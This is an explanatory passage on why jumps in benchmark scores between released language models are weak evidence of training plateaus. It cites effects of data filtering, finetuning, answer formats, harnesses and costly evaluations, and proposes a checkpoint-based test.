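### Why jumps between released systems are ambiguous

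A benchmark jump between two released models is the weakest evidence about plateaus, because the models differ in so many ways. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because it was trained on more text that was better filtered. Comparing these two models by size alone would wrongly suggest that smaller models are better at exam questions.

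Training after pretraining can also change a score. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, finetuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Learning the answer format alone can change a score a great deal, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B. When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the additional training text, most copies scored near zero on MMLU. When the share exceeded 20%, all copies scored around chance or above. The score would rise by about 25 percentage points, although much of that gain reflects learning to name an option.

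Many recent systems also go through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful answers or actions. They may use tools such as a code interpreter, and they run inside a harness, the software that passes them the task and manages their memory. Any of these can produce a large jump in performance on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the system completes each one correctly 90% of the time. It then finishes the task 12% of the time. If a new harness corrects half of the errors, the success rate per step rises to 95% and the system finishes 36% of the time, with no change to the model's weights.

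Such jumps can look sharper when testing is too expensive to repeat many times. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at a cyber-attack simulation from the UK's AI Security Institute costs about $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. If a system succeeds in 5% of attempts, ten attempts have a 60% chance of all failing. If they do all fail, a later system that succeeds in 30% of attempts would seem to have gained a new ability.

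Neither a jump nor a smooth rise in performance across released systems can confirm or refute a plateau mechanism. An index that combines many tests can rise steadily even when single skills appear abruptly, just as Wang and colleagues could build a smooth loss curve from many separate drops.

Developers could test whether a plateau explains a particular jump between products by running closely spaced pretraining checkpoints of the newer system with the same tools, prompts and harness. They would have to give each checkpoint the same post-training, or the test might measure only the ability to follow instructions. If the score still rose suddenly between two checkpoints, they could check whether the loss on the relevant tokens had been flat beforehand, and whether copying attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one gave it the skill. If all the checkpoints performed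 about equally well, the jump more likely came from changes made after pretraining.
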